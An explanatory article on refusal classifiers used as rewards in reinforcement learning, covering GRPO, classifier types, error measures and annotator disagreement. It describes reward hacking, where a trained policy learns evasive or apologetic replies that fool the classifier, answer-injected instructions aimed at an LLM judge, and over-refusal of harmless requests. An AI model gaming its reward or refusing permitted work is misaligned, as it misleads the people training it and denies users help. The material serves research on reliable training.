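# Refusal classifiers as reward signals: how accurate they are and how trained models game them

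## Refusals, rewards and the classifier between them

A refusal classifier is a model that reads a language model's response and outputs either a label for whether it declines the request or the probability that it does. Researchers use such classifiers to count how often a model refuses. Some also use the output as a reward, a number that determines which responses training makes more common. This second use is harder because the model being trained can learn to produce the kinds of responses that the classifier mislabels. This can happen even with a classifier that mislabels only four responses in a hundred, which is accurate enough to give a decent estimate of a refusal rate.

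### Refusal, over-refusal and evasion

A refusal is a response, in any wording, that declines to do what the prompt asks. For example, a user asks for a forged sick note and the model replies, "I can't help with faking a medical document."

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered. For example, a user asks how to shoot a portrait in low light, and the model replies, "Sorry, I can't give advice on shooting people." Safety training often causes this. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, describe refusal spreading from harmful prompts to harmless ones. A refusal classifier cannot detect over-refusal by itself, because whether a refusal is wrong depends on the prompt. Researchers therefore run the classifier on responses to prompts they already know are safe, so that every refusal it finds counts as an over-refusal.

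An evasive non-answer neither does what the prompt asked nor plainly refuses. For example, a user asks which of two hay fever tablets is more likely to cause drowsiness, and the model replies, "Everyone responds to medicines differently, and good sleep matters to health."

Researchers disagree about how to classify such replies. The grading rubric in *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of models playing characters, requires a direct statement of unwillingness or inability, so the hay-fever reply would not count as a refusal. The annotators for *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts for measuring exaggerated caution, counted a response as a full refusal even if it only offered alternatives, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used an even broader definition when they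 audited their trained models, counting topic avoidance and generic talk about AI policy as refusals. That definition would probably include the hay-fever reply.

A refusal classifier learns the definition of refusal used to label its training data. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) counted a response as a refusal if at least a set share of annotators labeled it one, and trained its classifier to predict that label.

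### How a reward changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model being trained the policy. The policy writes several responses to a prompt by sampling: it draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. A reward function gives each response a numerical score. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, then repeats the process with the updated policy. This method doesn't require anyone to supply example answers, but, as Balbastre and colleagues point out, a reward can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces at least occasionally.

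Much of the work on refusal rewards uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each response then gets an advantage:

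A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, m is the group's mean reward, s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (a measure of spread), and ε is a small constant, 0.0001 in the runs of Balbastre and colleagues. *OR Else* (2026) explains that ε prevents division by a spread at or near zero.

In an invented example, a group contains four responses to the request for a forged sick note. Each response's reward is the classifier's probability that it is a refusal. The rewards have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

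| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with faking a medical document." | 0.92 | +0.42 | +1.40 |
| "Honesty at work matters, and everyone needs rest." | 0.56 | +0.06 | +0.20 |
| "You should really see the doctor, but here is a draft." | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| "Here is your note, signed and dated." | 0.08 | −0.42 | −1.40 |

Training now makes the two upper responses more probable and the two lower ones less so. The second response refuses nothing, but it becomes more probable because the classifier scored it slightly above the group's average. The advantages of 1.40 and 0.20 come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by four when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by three, which is also common, gives 1.21 and 0.17.

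When the reward covers a whole response, every token in that response receives the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the score. GRPO also clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its old value (Balbastre and colleagues use 20 per cent), moving it further in the rewarded direction does not increase the objective further.

If all the responses in a group get the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group is mixed when each response is either safe or unsafe. If each response is safe with probability p, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. In the paper's trial runs on harmful prompts, half of the groups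 of eight contained only unsafe responses. The same calculation applies to refusals. A policy that refuses a prompt 5 per cent of the time produces a mixed group of eight about a third of the time, and one that refuses 1 per cent of the time does so in about one group in thirteen.

Dividing by the spread also has the opposite effect of magnifying trivial differences. Suppose four plain refusals score 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994. The top one gets an advantage of about 1.2, nearly as much as the clear refusal in the table, even though the gap in scores is meaningless. To avoid this, Balbastre and colleagues rounded their classifier's scores to two decimals, which would give all four refusals a score of 0.99 and an advantage of zero.

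### The KL penalty

Most GRPO recipes penalize the policy for drifting away from a reference model, a fixed copy that is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero where the policy and the reference model give a token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A weight, β, sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard defence against over-optimizing a reward model, which means pushing a score so hard that it stops tracking what its designers wanted.

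The penalty contains no information about refusals, so it restrains a policy equally whether the policy is learning the intended behaviour or a trick. It can also be weak. If the reference model opens a response with "Sorry" 10 per cent of the time and the policy now does so 60 per cent of the time, the penalty on that token is about 0.04, while the advantage may exceed 1. This assumes the usual estimate of the divergence and a β of 0.04, the value in both *DeepSeekMath* and the runs of Balbastre and colleagues. Kim and Kumar used a smaller β, 0.001. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematical reasoning, drops the penalty to leave the policy freer to explore.

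### Why a classifier gives the score

People can't practically read every response in a training run and label whether it is a refusal. Each run by Balbastre and colleagues was small by current standards, with batches of 64 responses for at most 150 steps, or no more than 9,600 responses. At ten seconds a response, one person would need about 27 hours to label them. The runs averaged about seventeen minutes on a single GPU, and there were 320 of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger run, in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a language model by reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps of 512 responses, or 5.3 million in total. People would also have to label the responses during training, because each step depends on the rewards from the one before.

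DeepSeek didn't need human labels because a program could check the answers to its tasks, by comparing the final number with the right one or running the code against tests. Refusals come in too many wordings for such a check. The simplest substitute is a list of set phrases. A trained classifier instead learns from examples that people have labelled, then labels the rest. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), which calls labelling by hand "slow and difficult", trained a classifier on hand-labelled ChatGPT responses and used it to label 10,000 more.

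DeepSeek's researchers did not use neural reward models, which include refusal classifiers, when training on reasoning tasks, because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale runs. Reward hacking, or reward gaming, means raising the score without producing the behaviour the score is meant to measure.

### Rewarding, penalising and filtering

A refusal score can enter training in three ways. One is to reward refusal when developers want the model to decline, especially on harmful prompts. This approach also applies outside safety. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model scores 0 for admitting it cannot solve a problem and −1 for a wrong solution, so that it does better by giving up than by bluffing.

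Developers penalise refusal where they want the model to answer. For instance, the safety training in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) penalises excessive refusal to stop the policy from achieving safety by declining everything.

A single reward can do both, depending on the prompt. One of those in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) detects refusals by matching patterns in the text and pays as follows:

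| Prompt | Refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Refusing earns 6 points more than answering on a risky prompt and 3 points less on a benign one. A policy that cannot distinguish the two therefore earns more on average by refusing whenever the chance of a risky prompt exceeds one in three. The researchers chose these rewards to create an incentive to over-refuse.

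The third use is filtering. The classifier runs on each response first and gives every refusal a fixed low score. Only the remaining responses go to a second judge, usually a general language model with grading instructions. This avoids judging responses that have already failed and keeps a lenient judge from awarding points to a polite refusal. It also makes the classifier's decision final for every response it flags.

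Balbastre and colleagues used one classifier, the garak refusal detector, in all three ways. Their task was unlearning, or training a model to stop giving out what it knows about a chosen person, such as Bruce Lee or Karl Marx, while still saying something useful about the wider topic. One reward was the detector's refusal probability. Another was higher when a response looked less like a refusal, provided it contained no terms from a forbidden list. A third gave refusals zero and had a language model grade everything else.

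### Measuring the classifier's errors

Checking a classifier means comparing its labels with people's labels on the same responses. Here "positive" means "judged a refusal". A false positive is an answer that the classifier mistakes for a refusal, and a false negative is a refusal that it misses. Suppose people and a classifier have each labelled 100 responses:

| | People: refusal | People: answer | Total |
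|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: refusal | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Classifier: answer | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The classifier produces 6 false positives and 2 false negatives. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are refusals, is 18 of 24, or 0.75. Recall, the share of refusals that the classifier flags, is 18 of 20, or 0.90. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.82. It is low when either precision or recall is low.

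Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that match, is 0.92 here, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 0.80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The classifier flags 24 per cent of responses and people flag 20 per cent. If the two sets of labels were independent, they would still agree on a refusal 4.8 per cent of the time (0.24 × 0.20) and on an answer 60.8 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.80), 65.6 per cent in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.92 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.77. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the classifier that never flags anything gets 0.

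Precision also depends on how common refusals are, which is a problem because training changes the refusal rate. If refusals fall from 20 in a hundred responses to 2 in a hundred and the classifier's error rates stay the same, recall remains 0.90 but precision drops to about 0.20, because false positives from the many answers now far outnumber the true positives.

None of these measures shows which errors a policy can exploit. It can exploit false positives when refusing raises its reward, and false negatives when refusing lowers it.

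### An earlier warning from robotics

Robotics researchers met this problem before refusal classifiers existed. Goals such as "the cloth lies smoothly over the box" are hard to write as a formula, so they trained classifiers on examples of success and used the predicted probability of success as the reward. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) cautioned that a policy can learn to exploit such a classifier. In one of their simulations, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. When trained against a classifier fixed in advance, it ended on average 2.71 metres from the goal in one version of the task and 3.93 metres away, farther than it started, in the other. With a reward based on whether the ant had actually reached the goal, the distances fell to 1.61 and 1.01 metres, so the task's difficulty does not explain the whole failure.

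Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth and shelve a book. With a fixed classifier as its reward, the arm scored 0 per cent on all three tasks. These failures alone don't show whether the arm fooled the classifier or the classifier's scores gave it too little to learn from. When the researchers had a person check the states that the classifier rated highest, the arm succeeded at draping every time and at pushing in 60 per cent of trials, but still never at shelving. They attribute the exploitation to states unlike any in the classifier's training examples. When the policy reaches such states, the classifier mistakenly gives some of them high success scores, and training then leads the policy back to them.

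## How a refusal classifier turns a response into a reward

Refusal classifiers can go wrong on responses unlike their training examples, as the robot arm's classifier did on unfamiliar states. Which responses they misjudge depends on the text they receive, the labels they learned from and the rule that turns their output into a reward. One of the invented replies to the sick-note request is a useful example to follow through these steps: "You should really see the doctor, but here is a draft." It sounds a little like a refusal but gives the user what they asked for.

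### What the classifier reads

Some classifiers receive only the response. *Model Card for distilroberta-base-rejection-v1* describes one that ProtectAI, a security company, built to flag refusals in a chatbot's output. The garak detector also scores only the response, as Balbastre and colleagues define it. Other classifiers receive the prompt as well, with markers separating the user's words from the model's. Examples are Nous Research's *Minos Refusal Classifier* and *Refusal Classifier*, by the independent developer natong19.

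Without the prompt, a classifier can't tell a refusal from text that was supposed to sound like one. If a user asks for a polite way to turn down a wedding invitation, "I'm so sorry, but I can't make it" is a good answer, but the classifier may label it a refusal. The classifier can also miss a response that ignores the request. If a model answers a request for a sick note with a soup recipe, it hasn't done what the user asked, but the recipe on its own looks like ordinary help. A classifier that also sees the prompt can get both cases right, provided its training data contained similar pairs of prompts and responses.

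Every classifier also has a maximum input length. ProtectAI's is 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 English words, and the sample code cuts longer texts to fit, removing the end by default. If a model writes 600 tokens of a story and then declines to finish it, the classifier scores only the story. In training, nothing the policy writes after token 512 affects the score.

The garak, Minos and natong19 classifiers all accept up to 8,192 tokens, which covers most responses. But for Minos and natong19, the prompt comes before the response and counts toward that limit, so when a user pastes in a long document, the end of the response is cut off.

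### From two scores to a probability

The sick-note reply is short enough to fit any of these limits. The classifier converts it to tokens, processes them and produces two numbers, called logits: z_r for refusal and z_n for non-refusal. A function called softmax turns them into a probability:

p = e^(z_r) / (e^(z_r) + e^(z_n))

If the logits are 1.10 for refusal and 1.34 for non-refusal, the refusal probability p is 0.44. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 5.10 and 5.34 would give the same result. The two probabilities always add up to 1, with no option for "neither", so even gibberish gets a refusal probability.

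Softmax also shrinks the differences between scores when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. natong19's example output gives a refusal probability of 1.0000 to both "I must respectfully decline your request" and "Sure! However, it's important to note that the following content is purely fictional." The sample code runs the model in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which the largest value below 1 is 0.9961, so anything above about 0.998 is rounded to exactly 1. A policy trained on these scores would get the same reward for both responses, so the reward would not favor the real refusal.

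Classifiers built on text-generating models compute scores differently. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (4 August 2026) announced one such model. A developer gives it the text to judge and a yes/no question, such as "Did the assistant refuse the request?" The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, but the scoring code keeps only those for "yes" and "no" and applies softmax to the pair.

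This normalisation can make an uncertain judgement look confident. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.01, with the other 0.96 spread over unrelated tokens. The normalised score is 0.75. In the model card for Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the sample code for one common server gives a response a score of exactly 0.5 if neither "yes" nor "no" is among the twenty most likely tokens. The code flags only scores above 0.5, so a refusal check would then record "no refusal". Shieldstral's training makes such cases unlikely on ordinary text, but a policy sometimes produces unusual text during training.

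### From a probability to a reward

The simplest rule sets the reward to 1 if the probability exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Another uses the probability itself as the reward. The table applies both rules to the four sick-note replies and shows the advantage GRPO would give each reply when refusal is the goal.

| Response | Raw probability | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
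| Plain refusal (0.92) | +1.40 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Remark about honesty (0.56) | +0.20 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Advice, then a draft (0.44) | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Finished note (0.08) | −1.40 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the evasive remark gets the same reward as the plain refusal. A threshold of 0.9 fixes that, but if no response in the group reaches 0.9, the policy learns nothing from that group. ProtectAI's scanner and Shieldstral's sample code both use 0.5, which is a reasonable default for classifying text, but there is no particular reason to use it for training.

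The raw probability keeps more information, including some that the policy shouldn't use. For example, adding an apology can raise a reply's score from 0.44 to 0.56 even if the reply still provides the note. Scaling the reward down doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so p, 10p and 2p − 1 all produce practically the same advantages. Scaling down the refusal score reduces its influence only when another part of the reward also varies.

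That is one reason to combine it with other terms. In a gated reward, one condition decides whether another score counts. Balbastre and colleagues built a reward of this kind to discourage refusals while their model unlearned a person:

R = 0.4F + 0.6FN

F is 1 if the response contains no forbidden terms and 0 otherwise. N is the garak detector's probability that the response is not a refusal. An answer with no forbidden terms earns up to 1.0, and any response with a forbidden term earns 0. A plain refusal with no forbidden terms still earns about 0.4. If seven of eight responses contain a forbidden term and the eighth is a plain refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of about +2.6, even though the reward was meant to discourage refusals and the classifier made no error.

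In the filtered reward, a language model judge grades each unflagged response by answering five true/false questions. One covers apologies, boilerplate about AI policy and generic filler, and an answer of "true" caps the reward at 0.2. The judge can therefore catch refusals that the detector missed, but it can't correct the detector's false positives.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* caps the reward for unsafe responses and refusals instead of giving them a fixed score. A separate model scores how helpful each response is. An unsafe response can score at most −10, and a safe refusal at most −5. Everything else keeps its helpfulness score. A refusal that the classifier misses is not capped, so its reward depends on its helpfulness score.

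### Phrase lists

A phrase list is the baseline for any trained classifier. garak, an open-source tool for testing the security of language models, includes two detectors that use one. The first searches the whole response for keywords from ChatGPT's refusal messages, ignoring case. The second checks whether the response begins with a familiar refusal prefix. ProtectAI also offers a rule-based version of its scanner.

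These lists need no labelled data and take almost no compute to run. But they miss any refusal that uses none of the listed phrases, and they flag any answer that contains one, such as a restaurant review beginning "I cannot recommend this place enough." A policy trained against a list can find both kinds of error by changing a few words.

garak's outputs contain a trap for anyone reusing them. Its keyword detector and its trained refusal detector return 1.0 when the model did *not* refuse, because in a security test a missing refusal is the problem. Someone who copied either number straight into a reward for refusing would be training the policy to comply. The prefix detector works the other way round and returns 1.0 when the response does begin like a refusal.

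### Small encoder classifiers

An encoder is a language model that reads a text as a whole and outputs numbers instead of more text. Developers add a small output layer to a general-purpose encoder such as BERT and train it on labelled responses. The encoders used for refusals have at most about 400 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while a typical guard model has several billion.

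| Classifier | Encoder | Reads | Token limit | Training data and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* | BERT | Response | 512 | 1,706 ChatGPT responses, labelled by hand |
| ProtectAI | DistilRoBERTa | Response | 512 | Several open datasets, about 10% refusals |
| garak | ModernBERT-base | Response | 8,192 | About 19,900 synthetic samples |
| Nous Research | ModernBERT-large | Prompt and response | 8,192 | 387,134 examples; label source not on the model card |
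| natong19 | mmBERT-base | Prompt and response | 8,192 | 112,102 samples, half refusals, labelled by other models |

The 2023 BERT classifier is now mostly of historical interest, but its data is unusually well documented. Reuter and Schulze sorted ChatGPT's responses into eight types, then merged these into two labels because some types were too rare to learn. Of the 646 responses labelled as refusals, only 346 were outright rejections. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 disputed something the prompt assumed, and 21 disavowed an answer and then gave it anyway. The sick-note reply resembles that last group, so this classifier might well label it a refusal.

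All of the data came from one chatbot, and 700 of the prompts were about political figures, mostly requests for poems. Reuter and Schulze found the responses to these easy to label because a refusal was usually not a poem. A classifier could likewise learn to check whether a response is a poem instead of whether it is a refusal.

ProtectAI combined refusals from several language models with normal responses from datasets made for training on human feedback. Refusals make up a tenth of the data, so a well-fitted classifier trained on it should output about 0.1 for a text with no evidence either way. One trained on natong19's even split should output about 0.5, so a text needs stronger evidence of refusal to reach the same threshold with ProtectAI's mix. ProtectAI's model is limited to English and case-sensitive, and the company warns that it may do badly on styles or topics missing from its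 training data.

Nous Research built Minos to remove refusals from its own synthetic training data. A mistake there affects one example, and no model adapts to it. natong19's classifier was meant to detect disclaimers, moralising and unsolicited advice as well as refusals, which is useful for removing preachy replies from a dataset. Using it to reward refusals would also reward a policy for writing the forged note under a disclaimer, while using it as a penalty would discourage useful warnings.

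Encoders are fast. ProtectAI's *No Refusal Scanner* reports an average of 58 milliseconds for a short text on an ordinary cloud processor, and 11 after conversion to an optimised format. On a GPU, the averages were 93 milliseconds before conversion and 7 after. These figures come from only five test runs, and the slow GPU figure may just reflect start-up time. At 7 milliseconds each, scoring the 512 responses in one of DeepSeek-R1's training steps one after another would take about four seconds. garak runs its detector on an ordinary processor by default, so it doesn't need a GPU.

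### Guard models that also detect refusals

Guard models are larger, and most exist to detect harmful content. A few also output a refusal label, because knowing that a response is harmless doesn't tell you whether the model refused. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a Python process and gets a harmless response whether the model helps or refuses.

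WildGuard, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 7 billion parameters and reads the prompt and response together. According to its *Model Card for WildGuard*, it outputs its verdicts as text, including a line such as "Response refusal: yes". Used this way, it gives a reward of 0 or 1, not a probability. It handles only English, and its training examples were at most 4,096 tokens long.

To make most of the training pairs, the researchers sent each prompt to several language models with an added instruction to refuse or comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the researchers recategorised any that didn't follow the instruction. When people checked 500 of these items, GPT-4's refusal labels matched theirs 95 per cent of the time. If that rate holds across the 35,642 pairs made this way, roughly 1,800 have a refusal label that people would reject.

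An early version of WildGuard did poorly mainly on answers that contained caveats or warnings, so Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write more of them. They also added responses that complete most of a list of tasks and decline one. WildGuard still has only one refusal label for the whole response, so a reward based on it can't distinguish a model that declines one task in five from one that declines all five.

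Qwen3Guard comes in versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and adds a refusal line to its safety verdict. Its 1.19 million training samples include human-written and synthetic text, with machine translation into 15 more languages. Several Qwen models labelled the unlabelled data, and their most frequent answer became the refusal label. According to the report, some noise remained, and a further round of corrections used another Qwen model as teacher.

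In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) train a 3-billion-parameter model of the same name on about 54.1 million samples, mostly from public datasets that they converted into yes/no questions. Refusal detection is one of many training tasks. They had a language model check the public safety labels and removed samples where it disagreed. This removes labeling mistakes, but probably also hard cases that the original annotators got right.

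Because Shieldstral produces its score in one pass, it takes less compute to run than a guard model that writes out its reasoning first. It fits on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. Mistral trained it on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and warns that it is less reliable on very long documents and on encoded or transliterated text. The developer can change the definition of refusal by rewording the question, without retraining the model, but the model may not apply the new definition exactly as intended.

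### Prompted judges

An LLM judge doesn't need to be trained on refusals, because the developer can put the definition of a refusal in its instructions. The judge can also read the prompt, the response and any other context the developer supplies. Balbastre and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-nano each prompt and response along with the name of the person to forget, which none of the encoders above could have used.

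Labels still influence a prompted classifier when they are used to choose its instructions. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4, including some with extra guidelines or step-by-step reasoning, and kept the one that did best across their evaluations. GPT-4's results on those evaluations therefore somewhat overstate how well it performs.

The usual objection to a judge is the time and money it takes. If a judge takes two seconds per response, scoring 512 responses one at a time takes 17 minutes. Running 64 requests at once cuts that to 16 seconds, which is tolerable, but every call still costs money. Rao and colleagues also object that hosted models change over time. A change in the middle of a run would alter the reward even if the training code stayed the same.

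A judge reads its instructions and the policy's response as one stream of text, so a response that contains instructions to the grader may influence the grade. To guard against this, one prompt in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tells the model never to follow instructions inside the message it is classifying. Another prompt lets the judge answer "refusal", "compliance" or "unknown". The "unknown" option means the judge doesn't have to guess, but the reward code has to assign it a value, and if that value is generous, a policy can learn to write responses that the judge labels "unknown". The benchmark scored only user prompts, with the response left blank, so it doesn't show how well any of the guardrail models detect refusals.

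### When classifiers learn from other classifiers

Most of the newer classifiers were trained at least partly on labels from other models. Taking a majority vote among several models reduces labelling errors when the models make different mistakes. If three labellers each make independent errors 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three are wrong on the same responses, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single labeller.

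Shared mistakes are likely here. Qwen3Guard's refusal labels came from models in one family, which have overlapping training data and probably classify refusals similarly. natong19 used a wider mix of refusal classifiers and an LLM judge, but also used an earlier version of the same classifier to select data in the final round, so that version's errors could have affected the new one.

Machine labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. natong19 reports an F1 of 0.99 on 5,800 test samples that resemble the training data. If the same vote produced the labels for those samples, the score measures agreement with the models that voted, and repeating a mistake they all made counts as correct. Similarly, auditing a trained policy with a second classifier is less independent than it seems if one of the two classifiers supplied labels for the other.

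### Synthetic refusals and a changing policy

Synthetic data also prepares a classifier poorly for some of the text it will score during reinforcement learning. WildGuard's examples were written mostly by finished chatbots instructed to refuse or comply, and such models tend to produce fluent text that clearly does one or the other. A policy in mid-training also produces half-refusals, repeated sentences and answers cut off at the length limit. Balbastre and colleagues expected worse, and instructed their judge to mark down, among other things, malformed output, fake aliases and "target-adjacent word salad".

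Classifier training sets rarely include such text. Reuter and Schulze's 2023 data had only three incoherent responses, which they excluded. This was sensible for measuring how often ChatGPT refuses, but a classifier trained on the remaining data has not learned how to label incoherent text, and softmax still forces it to favor one of its labels. That label may be close to arbitrary even when the classifier assigns it high confidence.

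More synthetic data can narrow the gap, especially if developers target known errors, as Rao and colleagues did. But they were correcting errors on a fixed collection of responses, and a policy's responses keep changing during training. If the classifier overrates an odd kind of text that starts out as one response in a thousand, training can make that text common, and the classifier's accuracy on the original collection wouldn't show this.

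## What counts as a refusal, and how well classifiers agree with people

Classifiers misjudge text from half-trained policies, and they also disagree with people about ordinary chatbot replies, partly because people disagree about what a refusal is. A classifier's error count therefore depends on which definition the annotators used.

### Reasons for refusing

*Cannot or Should Not?* defines a refusal broadly, as any response in which a model partly or completely declines an instruction. It sorts refusals into 16 categories and two groups. A model gives a "should not" refusal for legal, safety or policy reasons, and a "cannot" refusal when it lacks something the task requires. The table shows ten of the categories, mostly with invented examples.

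| Group | Category | Request that the model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Legal compliance | Forge a doctor's signature |
| Should not | Privacy | Find a stranger's home address |
| Should not | Information hazards | List the weak points of a bank's alarm system |
| Should not | NSFW content | Write a sexually explicit scene |
| Should not | Chain of command | Discuss a rival's product, against the developer's instructions |
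| Cannot | Modalities | Draw a picture, when the model produces only text |
| Cannot | Skills | Multiply two 40-digit numbers |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | Calculate the area of a four-sided triangle |
| Cannot | Missing context | Fix a program without seeing the code |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | Report the result of an election held after training |

Developers who reward or penalise refusals usually want to change "should not" refusals, but a classifier with one refusal label also flags "cannot" refusals. If a text-only model admits that it can't draw, a penalty on refusals lowers its reward, but a reply that pretends to include a picture may escape the penalty.

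Developers could avoid this by rewarding each kind of refusal differently, but the reasons for a refusal are hard to label. Many refusals have more than one reason. For example, a text model asked for a video showing π to 10^30 digits lacks both the modality and the skill. When four annotators independently categorised 501 refusals for *Cannot or Should Not?*, they all chose the same single category for only 27 per cent of them, and used four or more categories between them for another 10.2 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows several labels per item, was between 0.50 and 0.61 for each annotator compared with the majority.

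Those figures probably understate agreement on everyday refusals, because the researchers deliberately picked unusual examples. Many of the responses also gave no reason for refusing, so annotators had to infer one from the prompt. The researchers had already filtered out responses that weren't refusals, so the figures don't measure how often people disagree about whether a model refused.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) codes what a response does (full, partial or no compliance) separately from the rationale it gives and from extras such as hedging. Two annotators working independently gave the same compliance label to all 100 responses in a validation sample, and the same rationale label to all 77 that they both labelled non-compliant. So people can label even rationales consistently when the responses are plain and the categories don't overlap much.

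### Replies that people classify differently

Partial help is harder to classify. A user might ask for a diet and exercise plan and get the exercises with a polite refusal to discuss diet. The definition in *Cannot or Should Not?* counts this reply as a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives partial help its own label, but merges it with refusals when checking its automated judges. A developer training a model to be more helpful might prefer to count the same reply as an answer.

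A disclaimer followed by an answer is similarly hard to classify. "I'm not a lawyer, but the notice period is normally a month" answers the question but uses wording typical of refusals. If the disclaimer is long and the answer vague, people may reasonably disagree about whether the model helped.

Redirection means sending the user elsewhere or answering an easier question. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) call a reply such as "I'd recommend consulting a professional" a soft refusal. They call generic guidance that avoids usable detail degraded assistance, and they include both in their refusal totals. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which studies requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules, keeps "deflects" separate from "hard refusal".

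Refusals are hardest to identify from the text alone when a model claims ignorance. "I don't have any information about Bruce Lee" may be true of a small model and false of a large one. *Cannot or Should Not?* has categories for missing knowledge, so it would count an honest admission of ignorance as a refusal. If the claim is false, the model is withholding an answer, but a classifier that reads only the conversation can't detect this. The difference matters for unlearning, where real ignorance may be the goal.

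These choices can change a refusal rate considerably. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models in Russian against professional codes of ethics, includes 660 human-labelled responses to harmless tasks. The refusal share was 18.9 per cent (about 125 responses) by majority vote of three annotators, but 13.6 per cent (about 90) using an adjudicator's decisions. A classifier that matched one set of labels perfectly would make at least 35 errors when scored against the other.

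The LLM judge in *TenetBench* also agreed with people less on these harmless tasks, with a kappa of 0.70 for the type of refusal, compared with 0.88 on tasks that conflicted with a professional code. Refusals of harmless requests may be subtler. They may also be rarer, which tends to lower kappa even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

### What phrase lists miss and what they flag

Phrase lists do badly in most comparisons with people, but they fail in different ways. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 32 language models to design toxic proteins. Two annotators independently labelled 200 of the responses and settled their disagreements by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant responses. The researchers then compared three automated methods of detecting refusals with these labels. The error counts below follow from the published precision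 and recall.

| Method | Refusals missed, of 94 | Answers flagged, of 106 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 41 | 4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 7 | 13 | 90.0% | 0.80 |

The phrase list had 93.0 per cent precision but only 56.4 per cent recall, mostly because models often declined without using phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

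Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found an even larger gap with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They labelled 50 responses to harmful instructions by hand. Their phrase list flagged none of the answers as refusals, but it found only 36 per cent of the actual refusals, while a Llama guard model found 84 per cent. The published accuracies imply that there were 25 refusals, so the guard model's recall is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 65 to 94 per cent. The result still clearly favours the guard model over the phrase list.

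The guard model had an advantage here too. Yang and colleagues describe it as a dedicated safety model, and all the prompts were harmful. A safe response to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal, so detecting unsafe content is a fairly good substitute for detecting refusals.

Campbell and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their detector flagged too many responses. They studied requests from students defending computer systems in a security competition, and detected refusals with regular expressions (search patterns that allow for small differences in wording). Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses, with a Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators, of 0.80. The detector matched their majority label 80.0 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. It flagged half of the responses as refusals, while the researchers counted 35 per cent.

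By those percentages, the detector wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed only 5 refusals. This gives it a precision of 65 per cent and a recall of 93 per cent, almost the reverse of the results for the list that Quan and colleagues tested. It probably flagged so many answers wrongly because its patterns include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which are common in refusals but which a helpful assistant would also write when explaining a suspicious file.

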